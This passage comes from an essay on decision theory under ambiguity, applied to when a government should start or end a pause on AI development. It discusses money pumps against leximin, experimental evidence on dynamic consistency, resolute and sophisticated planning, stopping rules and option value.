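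A planner can search for a long time and still be consistent. *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017) studies a planner whose preferences stay consistent and who can bet on an urn with known odds or sample from one with unknown odds. Greater uncertainty about the odds makes the planner sample for longer, up to a threshold. Beyond that threshold, the planner bets on the known urn at once, without sampling.

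People who expect to change their minds can also be discouraged from starting a search. In *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025), a searcher opens boxes one at a time and follows a different cautious rule, trying to minimise the greatest possible regret. After an empty box, the searcher treats the remaining boxes as a new problem and may abandon the original plan. Searching is therefore worth less to someone who cannot commit to finishing it.

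### What people do in experiments

Theorists who allow for ranges of probabilities often have to give up either dynamic consistency or consequentialism, the assumption that only what can still happen matters. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2020), Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues tested which one people give up. In a Rotterdam laboratory in 2018, their 157 subjects could win €10 by betting on the colour of a card.

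The key task used a bag of 200 cards, half with odd numbers and half with even ones. In each half, 33 cards were red and the other 67 were blue or yellow in unknown proportions, which were the same in both halves. Subjects first chose a colour to bet on if the drawn card was odd and a colour if it was even. They then learned which it was and chose again.

The design closely resembles the recipe example. Betting on blue if odd and yellow if even wins with exactly 67 of the 200 cards, whatever the proportions. Betting on red both times wins with only 66. But once subjects know that the card is odd, blue wins with anything from 1 to 67 of the 100 remaining cards, and red wins with 33. Someone who dislikes unknown odds will want to switch to red.

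Subjects were dynamically consistent if they made the same choice before and after the news. To test consequentialism, Bleichrodt and colleagues compared the final choice with one from a separate bag of 100 cards, with no earlier stage. Overall, 66.2% of subjects were dynamically consistent and 73.2% were consequentialist. The researchers used the separate-bag choice and a second bet on the same 100 cards to identify 51 subjects as averse to unknown odds. Of these, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. Among the 66 who were neutral about unknown odds, 21% violated each.

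The 66.2% rate overstates how consistent the subjects were. Forty-three of them bet on red both times at the first stage, which gave a slightly lower chance of winning than the best combination and meant they could not switch to red later. Not counting these choices as consistent lowers the rate to 38.9% overall and to 17.6% among subjects averse to unknown odds. The most direct test comes from the 22 averse subjects who began with the blue-and-yellow combination. After the news, 17 switched to red and only four kept to their plan.

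According to Bleichrodt and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort (2012) gave similar results, with 32.2% of subjects dynamically consistent and about 73% consequentialist. Unlike the subjects in Rotterdam, those subjects only imagined receiving the information.

The stakes were small, since choosing the worse combination cost only about five cents on average. The subjects in Rotterdam also didn't know at the first stage that they would get a second choice. The experiment therefore shows that many people change their minds in this situation, but not whether they would have predicted this or paid to avoid the news.

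## Can a planner who changes course be exploited, and what would prevent it?

Nobody in the Rotterdam experiment tried to profit from the subjects' changes of mind. One way to do so is a money pump, a series of offers that someone accepts because they prefer what each one gives them, but that together leave them paying for something they could have kept for free.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, begins with an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. The academic prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more, and slips the dean $20 to get it. An associate professorship at $5,500 carries more prestige for slightly less money, so the academic pays another $20 to switch. The full professorship again offers more prestige for slightly less money, so the academic pays a third $20 and ends up with the original offer, $60 poorer.

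The academic's preferences form a cycle at a single moment. Leximin puts all options in one ranking, so it has no such cycles, and neither does set-based leximin. But if a planner prefers resuming AI until a report arrives and then prefers extending the pause, those preferences form a cycle over time, which an exploiter can also use.

### A pump built around a report

Set-based leximin, which counts each distinct outcome once, can reverse a plan when a favourable report arrives. Suppose a planner using it plans to extend a pause, which is worth 2, 2 and 1 in the three states. Before the report, an exploiter offers to swap this plan for one that resumes if the report is favourable. The fee is 0.1, due only in the state where resuming yields 3. If the report is favourable, the exploiter offers to swap back for another 0.1, due whichever of the two remaining states occurs.

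| The planner holds | Favourable, state 1 | Favourable, state 2 | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend, at the start | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Resume, after one swap | 1 | 2.9 | 1 |
| Extend, after two swaps | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1 |

At the start, the planner compares {1, 2.9} with {1, 2} and accepts the swap, because the worst outcomes are equal and 2.9 is better than 2. After a favourable report, it compares {1.8, 1.9} with {1, 2.9} and swaps back, because a worst outcome of 1.8 is better than a worst outcome of 1. It ends with the plan it began with, less the fees. The argument uses only the order of the outcomes, so 1.9 stands for anything slightly worse than 2.

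The planner has paid for a final position that its own rule, applied at the start, would have ranked below the original one, because the second-worst outcome is 1.8 instead of 2.

A government that switches between plans loses money even if no opponent exploits it, because it has to pay to close laboratories and then to reopen them.

### Why the fee cannot fall in every state

The exploiter can't charge the first fee in every state. If the 0.1 were due in all of them, resuming would be worth 0.9, 2.9 and 0.9, and the planner would refuse because the worst outcome would be below 1.

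Different numbers would not help the exploiter. Suppose a planner compares worst outcomes first, and prefers resuming before a favourable report but extending after it. Then, in the favourable states, the worst outcome of extending must be at least as good as that of resuming. The two plans have the same outcomes in the unfavourable states, so the same holds across all states. The planner can therefore have preferred resuming at the start only if the overall worst outcomes were equal. Any fee due in every state breaks that tie in favour of extending.

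This matters because standard money pumps rely on such fees. Gustafsson calls an option with a fee due in every state a "souring" of the original, and assumes that anyone who prefers X to Y also prefers some souring of X to Y. The idea is that someone with a real preference would pay at least a small fee to satisfy it. Leximin and set-based leximin both violate this assumption. When two options have equal worst outcomes, a planner who follows either rule can prefer one option without being willing to pay any fee for it in the worst state.

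Gustafsson also describes a weaker kind of exploitation, in which the exploiter gains only with some probability but risks no loss. The pump above is similar, except that the planner has no probabilities. The exploiter gains 0.1 or 0.2 if the report is favourable and neither gains nor loses if it is unfavourable.

### A pump built by redrawing the list

Leximin that counts every state resists the pump built around a report, but dividing a state in two can reverse the rule's ranking of the options without providing any evidence. In the earlier example, alignment fails in state x if the planner resumes, a rival breaks the pause in state y if the planner extends it, and neither catastrophe happens in state z.

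Suppose the planner starts with the plan to extend. The exploiter charges a fee of 1 for each swap, due only in z. Between the swaps, the exploiter divides x into two kinds of alignment failure.

| The planner holds | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend, at the start | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Resume, after one swap | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Extend, after x is in two parts and the planner has swapped back | 5 | 0 | 2 |

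With three states, the sorted outcomes are 0, 6, 8 for resuming and 0, 4, 5 for extending, so the planner pays to switch to resuming. When state x is split in two, the sorted outcomes become 0, 0, 6, 8 for resuming and 0, 2, 5, 5 for extending, so the planner pays to switch back to extending. Extending now yields 2 in z instead of the original 4, and no more than before in x or y.

The exploiter can then divide y in two. Both plans now have two catastrophic states, and resuming has the better third-worst outcome, so the planner will pay to resume again. Dividing x once more switches the planner back to extending. If the fees get smaller each time, the exploiter can repeat this until extending is worth almost nothing in z.

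Whoever draws up the list can therefore profit without knowing anything about which state is actual. For example, a consultancy might keep a government's register of AI risks and earn money whenever the government changes course. It could cause those changes by adding only accurate entries to the register.

It is less clear that a planner who is exploited this way is irrational. Gustafsson counts a money pump as evidence of irrationality only if the victim knows the whole series of offers in advance, because even a rational person can lose to someone who knows more. A planner who knew that x was about to be divided could use the longer list at once and refuse the first offer. But the exploiter's only extra knowledge here is how the list will change. A rule that lets someone profit from knowing this is flawed, even if the planner using it has made no mistake.

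### Why leximin resists both pumps on a fixed list

If the list of states stays the same, no series of swaps can exploit a leximin planner, even one who considers each offer in isolation. When the planner accepts a swap, the new plan ranks higher across the states that are still possible. The swap leaves outcomes in the other states unchanged, so they don't affect the comparison, and the new plan also ranks higher across the original list.

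If each switch is to a plan that leximin ranks higher, the final plan ranks above the first. A money pump has to end with a plan that is worse than the first in some states and better in none, and leximin ranks such a plan below the first. A series of such switches therefore can't form a money pump.

In the money pump built around a report, a planner who counts every state refuses the first swap, because leximin ranks extending the pause (1, 2, 2) above resuming (1, 1, 2.9). In the other pump, a planner who always uses the three-state list pays once to resume and then stays with that choice. This isn't exploitation, because the fee buys something the planner prefers. A planner who always uses the four-state list never leaves the plan to extend.

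A planner could also protect itself when the list changes by fixing the weight of each state at the start. When x is divided in two, the parts share its weight, and leximin compares the total weight at each level of outcome instead of the number of states. But these weights behave like probabilities, and whoever draws up the first list decides how much each danger counts. The remedy also works only when a state already on the list is divided, and gives no weight to a danger that nobody had thought of.

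### Naive, sophisticated and resolute planners

A planner whose preferences do change can still avoid losses by planning differently. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, explains the possible ways of planning with an example from Hammond's early work. Someone's first choice is to try an addictive drug and stop before it does harm, their second is never to take it, and their last is to become an addict. Once addicted, they will prefer to keep taking it.

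A naive person starts something addictive, planning to stop in time, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated person foresees this and never starts. A resolute person starts and then stops as planned, even though they no longer want to. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice, in which the planner treats the first evaluation "as dispositive of evaluation in the future" (quoted in Lotito).

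In the pump built around a report, a set-based planner initially ranks accepting the first swap and keeping it as the best plan, refusing as second, and accepting and then swapping back as the worst. The naive planner accepts the first swap, swaps back after a favourable report, and so ends up with the plan it ranked worst. The sophisticated planner foresees that it would swap back if it accepted, so it refuses and keeps its 2, 2 and 1. The resolute planner accepts the first swap and turns down the second.

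However, a planner with foresight can still be exploited by another kind of offer. Suppose the planner holds the plan to resume, worth 1, 3 and 1, and will be free to switch to extending after the report at no charge. An exploiter offers a contract that removes this freedom, for a fee of 0.1 due only in the state where resuming yields 3. The sophisticated planner knows that it will extend without the contract, so it compares {1, 2.9} with {1, 2} and signs. It thereby agrees to pay for the plan to resume, which it could have carried out for free.

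The naive planner expects to keep to its plan, so it sees no need for the contract. It later switches to extending without paying. The resolute planner keeps to its plan without a contract.

| Type of planner | Final outcomes when offered the two swaps | Final outcomes when offered the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.9, 1.8, 1 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Sophisticated | 2, 2, 1 | 1, 2.9, 1 |
| Resolute | 1, 2.9, 1 | 1, 3, 1 |

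In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz described the choice facing a person who foresees a change of mind. In his model, a consumer spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and gives less weight to later pleasures. A consumer who is free to reconsider will keep to the plan only if the discount rate is constant, so that the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. Otherwise, the consumer keeps revising the plan although nothing unexpected has happened.

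Strotz thought a rational person who noticed this would either precommit, by removing later options or penalizing them as the contract does, or treat future disobedience as a further constraint and choose, in words that Siniscalchi quotes, "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow".

Consistent planning, the second strategy, requires the planner to predict its later choices accurately, including choices between options that will then seem equally good. In the version Siniscalchi studies, the planner breaks a later tie using its preferences at the point just before it. This rule would not help a maximin planner choose between extending and abandoning after a "hard" report, because the plans containing those options also tie at the start.

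Consistent planning can also leave the planner worse off. Siniscalchi gives an example of a planner who uses maxmin expected utility and bets on one of two possibilities after seeing a signal. In an illustrative version, the signal has a 90% chance of being right under every probability assignment in the planner's set. But once a particular signal arrives, the probability that it is right ranges from 0 to about 95% across those assignments. The planner then bets against the signal, because following it loses for certain in the worst case, while betting against it has at least about a 5% chance of winning.

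A planner who could commit in advance would follow the signal and have a 90% chance of winning. One who knows they cannot commit expects only a 10% chance. Without any signal, the lowest probability of winning is 5%, so the signal adds 85 percentage points with commitment and 5 without. Siniscalchi notes that in other examples the planner would pay to avoid the information.

The resolute planner does well in all these cases, but it must choose an option that it considers worse when it chooses. After the favourable report, it turns down a guaranteed 1.8 for a plan that may yield 1. Gustafsson examines six accounts of how a person could do this and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments. If the person acts against a preference that already covers everything they care about, the choice is irrational. If they change their preferences to fit the plan, they concede that the original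 preferences were at fault. If adopting the plan makes departure impossible, they have an option to bind themselves that the original problem did not include.

One of the six, a more modest approach, has the planner keep to the plan unless it strictly prefers to depart. This would stop the maximin planner from abandoning the pause after a "hard" report, because that planner is only indifferent. Gustafsson accepts that someone could behave this way, but sees nothing irrational in departing when neither option is preferred. The approach is useful as a habit, even if rationality does not require it.

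### When a successor carries out the plan

All of this assumes that one planner both makes the plan and carries it out, but a long pause may outlast the government that begins it. Resolve means standing by one's own earlier decision. A successor government did not make the decision to pause, and may have won office by opposing it.

Strotz described a person in an "intertemporal tussle" with himself, and later economists often model such a person as a series of selves playing a game against each other. Siniscalchi prefers to describe one individual who, at the start, has preferences over whole decision trees. If that individual wants an option removed and must make an irrevocable decision now, there is a case for removing it, even though the individual will later regret the loss. If there are really several selves, it is unclear whose welfare should count, and an adviser needs a further standard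 for weighing them. Successive governments fit the model of several selves, because they are made up of different people with separate mandates.

A government cannot be resolute on behalf of its successor, but it can precommit, for example through a cap fixed in law or a treaty with penalties for early withdrawal. It can also plan sophisticatedly, by predicting what the successor will do and starting a pause only if it is worthwhile given that prediction. However, precommitment removes options that the successor might need if a new danger appears, and sophisticated planning may mean giving up the best pause because the successor would not complete it.

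A successor may still have reasons to honour the plan. Other countries may have paused because they relied on it, and breaking it may make later promises less credible. The successor can weigh these consequences when it decides, so they belong in the outcomes, and acting on them requires no special resolve.

Leximin reduces the problem but does not remove it. If both governments use leximin, list the same states and rank the outcomes in the same way, the successor will agree with the plan at each decision, because the proof of consistency does not depend on who is deciding. The proof does not apply if the successor has a different rule or list, or thinks delay is worse than its predecessor did.

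### Hammond's argument from consequences

The pumps show that changing course can leave a planner worse off, but whether they also show that the preferences behind it are irrational is a separate question. The economist Peter Hammond has argued since the 1970s that a rational person's choices should depend on the consequences available and not on how a decision tree arranges them.

Hammond illustrates the idea with a story from Savage. A car costs $2,134.56 without a radio and $2,228.41 with one, and the buyer is tempted by the radio because the difference seems small. But he then realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. The consequences are the same in both cases, so he concludes that he was about to make a mistake.

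The formal version covers every finite decision tree. For each set of states that may remain possible, the planner ranks consequences by which of any two it would regret choosing. Hammond calls these rankings "prerational" if they can explain the planner's behaviour in every tree as avoiding consequences it would predictably regret.

This leads to the sure-thing principle. Suppose plans f and g differ if an event E occurs, and both lead to h otherwise. In one tree, the planner chooses between the whole plans at the start. In another, the planner first learns whether E has occurred, and chooses between f and g only if it has. Both trees offer the same consequences, so the planner must make the same choice in both. In the second tree, h is no longer possible when the planner chooses. The ranking of the whole plans must therefore match the ranking of f and g given E, whatever h is.

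Set-based leximin fails this test because the outcome after an unfavourable report affects how it ranks resuming and extending. By similar reasoning, Hammond derives a complete and transitive ranking and the independence axiom, under which mixing each of two lotteries with the same chance of a third should not change how they rank.

To derive expected utility from these conditions, Hammond needs further assumptions, including continuity, which he points out excludes lexicographic preferences. Hammond's *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives a lexicographic form of expected utility from the consequentialist axioms and some additional assumptions. So a leximin planner with a fixed list can accept the demand that only consequences should matter. The argument does not apply when someone redraws the list, because it assumes a fixed, finite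 set of states.

Hammond's "consequentialism" is a stronger premise than it looks. Siniscalchi notes that it differs significantly from the usual requirement that a planner look only at what can still happen. *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty* separates it into three parts, any of which a critic can reject: dynamic consistency, separability (ignoring the branches that can no longer occur) and the reduction of a staged plan to the outcomes it gives in each state.

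### From consequences to losses

Steele (2010), in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, criticises Hammond's argument and proposes a related one that she thinks achieves its aims better. Her argument resembles a diachronic Dutch book, a series of bets placed at different times that together guarantee a loss. Someone who breaks the sure-thing principle can dismiss a general demand about decision trees by saying that the structure of a tree matters to them, but will find it harder to explain why they paid for something they already had.

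Gustafsson builds an argument of this kind against violations of independence, citing earlier versions by Hammond and Steele. It has the same structure as the contract offered to the sophisticated planner. Someone holds an option, foresees that they will later swap part of it for something they now consider worse overall, and pays at the start to avoid the later offer, though they could have kept the original option for free by refusing every offer. In Gustafsson's version they pay the fee in every state, so the loss is certain.

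A similar pump works against people who dislike unknown odds, including the maxmin planner with a range of probabilities. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Suppose such a person holds a ticket that becomes a bet on "red or yellow" if a coin lands heads and a bet on black if it lands tails.

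An exploiter will offer to exchange the person's bet for one on "black or yellow" after heads, or for one on red after tails. Each exchange costs two small fees, and the person will accept whichever is offered. Before the toss, though, the chance of winning is exactly 1/2 with or without the exchanges, whatever the proportions in the urn. Someone who foresees this will pay one fee at the start to make the exploiter go away.

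A rectangular set of probabilities prevents this exploitation. It allows the black balls to be plentiful after heads and absent after tails, so the planner values the original ticket at only 1/6 of the prize. The planner therefore wants the exchanges from the start and will not pay to avoid them. This approach has the same drawback as the two training recipes.

These arguments depend on contestable premises. One is that the rationality of a choice depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the planner can still reach, which defenders of resolute choice deny. Another is that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force someone into an irrational choice in one possible situation. Without that premise, a government could reply that it will never meet anyone offering such trades.

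For people who deny that a guaranteed loss matters, Steele turns to an argument by the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld that distinguishes theories that give up independence from those that give up a complete ranking. She thinks the central question is how to model a future choice between branches that the planner considers equally good, and she considers how someone might resist Seidenfeld's conclusions. The same modeling question arises for maximin, because its failures in the pause example all come from ties.

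### Can breaking separability be reasonable?

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, argue that some people break the sure-thing principle for good reasons and need not become inconsistent by doing so. In their opening example, from the economist Peter Diamond, someone has one indivisible good to give to Robbie or Bobbie, who would benefit equally. Many people would toss a coin to decide. But the person is indifferent about who receives the good whether the coin lands heads or tails, so case-by-case reasoning implies that the toss has no value.

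The toss adds an equal chance for each. Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that a 50% chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good itself. If so, spreading the chances is valuable in itself.

They then add a third person, who can have the good without a coin toss. Tossing a coin between the other two imposes a small loss on whoever wins. A planner who cares about fairness may choose the toss. But once the coin has landed, giving the good to the third person would avoid the loss, so the planner seems bound to break the plan.

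Bradley and Stefánsson reply that ignoring the result of the toss would destroy the fair chances it gave. Even tossing again would be unfair, because the person who lost the first toss would then have had a 3/4 chance of winning overall. The planner therefore has a reason to honour the result when the time comes, and can foresee this at the start. A government that drew lots to decide which laboratory could restart first would have a similar reason to respect the draw.

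Anyone who gives this reply must give up the idea that only the future matters, unless the description of an outcome includes whether it came about fairly. Gustafsson prefers to change the description. If fairness matters, receiving a treat fairly and receiving it unfairly are different outcomes, so honouring the toss breaks no axiom. Both sides agree that honouring the toss is reasonable, but they disagree about how to represent it.

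Bradley and Stefánsson instead give up reduction for people who dislike unknown odds. Learning something can make the odds of a bet less clear, so a planner who knows that information will arrive before the choice is in a different position from one who must choose now. The first planner can foresee this and choose accordingly.

Neither defence helps a planner who is exploited by one of the two pumps, because no one receives a fair chance that a later swap would take away, and there are no odds that could become less clear to the planner.

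### Leximin and continuity

One of Gustafsson's arguments, the one for Continuity, does apply to leximin on a fixed list. Continuity requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse than Y. Someone violates it if they prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any chance of death, however small, to get the second bar.

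Leximin has the same structure. Suppose resuming is worth 9 in 999 of 1,000 listed states and 0 in the last. A leximin planner would exchange this for an option worth 1 in every state, however long the list was. An exploiter who offered protection against a single remote catastrophe could therefore take almost everything the planner had in the other states.

Gustafsson calls the corresponding argument with probabilities only "almost" a money pump. The exploiter collects a fixed fee for removing an arbitrarily small chance of the worst outcome. The buyer always gets something, so the loss is never certain. Gustafsson concedes that the principle forbidding this purchase may be less plausible than the one forbidding paying for nothing, but still finds it compelling.

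In a note, Gustafsson discusses a version of leximin that compares the probabilities of outcomes instead of counting states. It satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but violates continuity. A planner who follows it cannot be led through a series of choices to a sure loss. When all states on a fixed list are equally probable, this version gives the same ranking as ordinary leximin.

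The remaining dispute is about how bad the worst outcome is. Gustafsson thinks making any finite sacrifice for a tiny reduction in risk looks fanatical, but allows that an infinite difference between outcomes might justify it. A planner who regards human extinction as infinitely worse than a delayed technology could knowingly make that sacrifice. Leximin requires the same sacrifice when the worst outcome is only a very large loss, and there it is harder to defend.

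## When would leximin allow a pause on AI to end?

A planner who uses leximin gives up large gains in many states to avoid a catastrophe in one, and so may find a pause much easier to start than to end. Leximin does allow a restart, under a simple condition that can be stated exactly.

### The stopping rule

Suppose that all catastrophes are equally bad and no outcome is worse. At any point during the pause, the planner can either resume now, or extend the pause and then make the best later choices. The table groups the states still possible by the outcomes of these two options. Each letter is the number of states of one kind.

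| | Extending avoids catastrophe | Extending ends in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming now avoids catastrophe | all other states | m |
| Resuming now ends in catastrophe | k | c |

Resuming ends in catastrophe in k + c states, and extending in m + c. Leximin prefers the option with fewer catastrophes, and c is part of both totals, so only k and m matter:

- if k is greater than m, the planner extends;
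- if m is greater than k, the planner resumes;
- if they are equal, the planner compares the next-worst outcomes, and so on.

In the main pause example, k is 1 and m is 0 after a "hard" report, so the planner extends the pause. After an "easy" report, both are 0, and resuming is better on the next-worst outcomes.

A longer case with five possible states shows how the counts change over time. The first three states are different ways alignment may fail, A, B and C. A year of research will reveal whether A or B is actual, and a second year will reveal whether C is. In the fourth state, alignment is easy, but a rival would break the pause during its second year, with catastrophic results. In the fifth, alignment is easy and the pause holds.

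| | A | B | C | Rival breaks pause | Pause holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resume now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Resume after one year, unless research finds A or B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Resume after two years, unless research finds A, B or C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 7 |

At the start, k is 3 and m is 1, so the planner pauses. If the first year's research finds neither A nor B, three states remain, and k and m are both 1. Resuming then gives 0, 3 and 8, and extending gives 0, 5 and 7. The planner extends the pause because that raises the second-worst outcome from 3 to 5. If the second year brings neither failure C nor a breach, k and m are both 0. Resuming then gives 7 and waiting another year would give less, so the pause ends.

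The counts k and m depend on what the planner's "best later choices" are. Suppose that competing with the rival were less harmful, so that the fourth column read 7, 6 and 0. The planner's best plan would then be to resume after one year. Under that plan, the rival never gets the chance to break the pause, and failure C leads to catastrophe whether the planner resumes now or in a year. At the start, k would be 2 and m would be 0.

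### Making a danger unlikely is not enough

Suppose that the pause has lasted two years, and research has cut the probability of failure C from 30% to 0.1% without ruling it out. One more year would settle whether C is actual. Resuming gives 0 if C is actual and 7 if not, while extending the pause gives 5 and 6. Leximin requires the planner to extend, because the worst outcome of extending is 5 and the worst outcome of resuming is 0. It would require the same if the probability of C were still 30% or only one in a billion.

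A planner who maximises expected utility changes course, if we treat these outcomes as utilities:

| Probability of C | Resume | Extend |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.1% | 6.993 | 5.999 |

The expected-utility planner switches from waiting to resuming when the probability of catastrophe falls below one in six. This threshold would be lower if the catastrophe were much worse. At a probability of 0.1%, the planner keeps waiting only if the catastrophe has a value below −994, on a scale where a year of needless delay lowers the value by 1.

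Models that weigh risks by their probability tend to favour ending a pause at some point. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if a superintelligent AI succeeded in reversing ageing. Launching immediately would then give them a longer expected life than never launching, unless the risk of killing everyone exceeded about 97%. When safety work reduces the risk over time, the best delay is usually a few years. In this model, never launching is best only if the initial risk is extremely high and safety work barely reduces it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* likewise finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity.

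Safety research produces little evidence that would exclude a state altogether. A system that has passed every test may still fail in an untested situation. A mathematical proof can exclude a failure only under assumptions about the system and its surroundings, so the planner must still list a state in which an assumption is false. Repairs raise the same difficulty because they may not work.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models safety research as reducing risk proportionally. If S is the stock of safety knowledge, the monthly chance of catastrophe is multiplied by e^(−S), which shrinks but never reaches 0. A regulator who wants the risk below a ceiling can still get it there. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced system's risk starts at about 57 times the ceiling, so it must be halved about 5.8 times. That would take at least 17.2 months with all computing power devoted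 to safety. A leximin planner in the same model would have as many catastrophic states at the end as at the beginning, because research makes them less likely without ruling any out.

A single failure of the right kind rules out every state in which the system is safe, but no number of successes rules out every state in which it is unsafe. A year without a breach also rules out the states in which a rival would have broken the pause that year, so m can fall while k stays the same.

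### Leaving negligible states off the list

A defender of leximin can reply that nobody lists every conceivable disaster. If C has a probability of 0.1%, the planner may treat it as impossible and resume.

This requires a probability cutoff, and if the cutoff applies to single states, what it excludes depends on how finely the planner divides them. With a cutoff of 0.5%, a failure with a probability of 30% stays on the list. If researchers divide that failure into 100 equally likely kinds, each has a probability of 0.3% and all of them drop off the list. The planner would have to apply the cutoff to groups of similar states, and so decide which states belong together.

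A cutoff can also make the planner inconsistent. Suppose a state has a probability of 0.2%, which is below the cutoff, so the planner ignores it and plans to resume whatever the next report contains. There is a 10% chance that the report will be alarming, and it is certain to be alarming if that state is actual. An alarming report would raise the state's probability to 2%, which is above the cutoff. If resuming is catastrophic in that state and extending the pause is not, the planner would then extend the pause, although it knew from the start that this report might come.

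The planner can avoid the reversal by fixing the list of states in advance. It keeps every state whose probability some expected report could raise above the cutoff before a decision, and permanently drops the rest. It might then exclude from the start a state in which C is actual but all the research is reassuring, which would allow the pause to end. But the planner then needs a probability for every state after every report, so it is no longer completely ignorant.

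Mistaking a lack of proof for a low probability is also dangerous in practice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes how regulators often disregarded possible harms, such as lung disease from asbestos, because nobody had proved a causal link. By the time someone had proved it, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

### Extending again and again

If a government plans to extend a pause every year for as long as k exceeds m, and k still exceeds m after every report for 20 years, then all 20 extensions follow the plan. This is true even though the government may look as if it keeps breaking its word. A plan can be dynamically consistent even if no report could ever end the pause.

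A pause can end only if the decision tree contains a report after which the planner would resume. If there is no such report, the plan is in effect a permanent ban, even if it is called temporary. A government can check this before the pause begins.

A different problem arises when the tree has no last date. Suppose there are two states, and a longer pause always makes the outcome of resuming slightly better in the bad state but worse in the good one. In a made-up example, resuming after n years gives an outcome of n/(n + 1) in the bad state and 2 + 7/(n + 1) in the good state.

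| Resume after | Bad state | Good state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.50 | 5.50 |
| 2 years | 0.67 | 4.33 |
| 3 years | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| 9 years | 0.90 | 2.70 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

Under leximin, resuming after two years is better than resuming after one because the worst outcome is better. The same holds for three years over two, and for every further year, so the planner always has a reason to wait one more year. A planner who always does so never resumes, which is the worst option. Someone who gave both states equal probability and maximised expected utility would not wait at all, because each year of waiting loses seven times as much in the good state as it gains in the bad one.

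The proof that leximin is dynamically consistent doesn't help here, because it concerns best plans and this example has none. For every finite pause, a longer one is better. Backward induction can't begin either, because there is no last choice. A final date solves both problems. If the planner must resume by year 20 or not at all, the best plan is to resume in year 20. But the planner must be unable to move the date, or the same reasoning for a longer pause will apply again in year 20.

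Whether never resuming is the worst outcome depends on whose interests count. Bostrom argues that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone now alive will die anyway, and about 170,000 people die every day. On that view, a permanent pause is itself a kind of catastrophe. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, points out Bostrom's single-minded focus on people alive today. A planner who also cares about later generations could rank a permanent pause well above extinction. For that planner, the pause in the table would still have no best length only if never resuming remained worse than resuming after some long delay.

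### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have long studied when to delay an irreversible decision. According to *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and also Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that a society expecting to learn more should favour choices that keep it flexible, even if it is not risk-averse. The benefit of flexibility is called option value.

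In this example, safe and unsafe are equally likely, and nobody can undo a restart.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Resume now | 9 | 0 |
| Wait a year, then resume | 8 | 0 |
| Wait a year, then stay paused | 4 | 4 |

If the planner will learn nothing during the year, resuming now has an expected value of 4.5 and the other two plans have 4, so an expected-utility planner resumes. If it will learn which state is actual, it can wait and then resume only if resuming is safe. That plan yields 8 or 4, with an expected value of 6, which is 2 more than waiting without news, so the planner waits. If it could reverse a restart without loss, it could resume now and stop on bad news, so it would have no reason to wait.

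In this example, a leximin planner starts a pause whether or not it expects news, because even a permanent pause has a worst outcome of 4 instead of 0. News improves the plan's outcomes from 4 and 4 to 4 and 8, and without it the pause would never end.

### Does the prospect of learning justify more caution?

Gollier and colleagues show that whether a planner who expects better information should be more careful in the meantime depends on the planner's attitude to risk. In their model, people consume a possibly toxic good in two periods, and part of what they consume in the first stays in the environment and adds to the damage in the second. Between the periods, scientists report on how severe the damage will be. Gollier and colleagues ask whether more informative reports should make people consume less in the first period.

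Better information lets people adjust their later consumption to the danger, which makes them better off on average and so gives them less reason to make sacrifices now. But it also makes their later consumption vary more with the news, so people who dislike a variable future will want to save something now.

The balance depends on the utility function v. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much someone dislikes risk. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how much someone saves in response to future risk. Gollier and colleagues find that better information reduces initial consumption only if P is at least 2A. This condition is also sufficient when the risk is small, when the damage has only two possible levels, or when 1/A changes linearly with consumption, as it does for a common family of utility functions.

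If relative risk aversion is a constant γ, then A is γ/x and P is (γ + 1)/x at consumption x, so the condition holds only if γ is at most 1. Estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100. In a numerical example with γ = 0.5, replacing useless reports with fairly informative ones cuts first-period consumption from 10 to 4. If people also cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays, consumption falls below 2. With γ = 2, better information increases early consumption without this constraint and has a mixed effect with it.

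If we treat the rank r of an outcome as an amount of consumption, the utilities −(n + 1)^(−r) that reproduce leximin have constant absolute risk aversion, so P equals A, which is less than 2A. Without irreversibility, a very cautious planner with these utilities would be less restrained at the start if it expected better information, because being able to avoid bad outcomes later would relieve much of its worry about them. An argument for pausing now because scientists will know more later therefore depends on a restart being irreversible, as well as on caution.

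### Pauses that erode or become permanent

Waiting has option value only if it keeps both choices open. A pause may fail to do so because it breaks down or because nobody can lift it.

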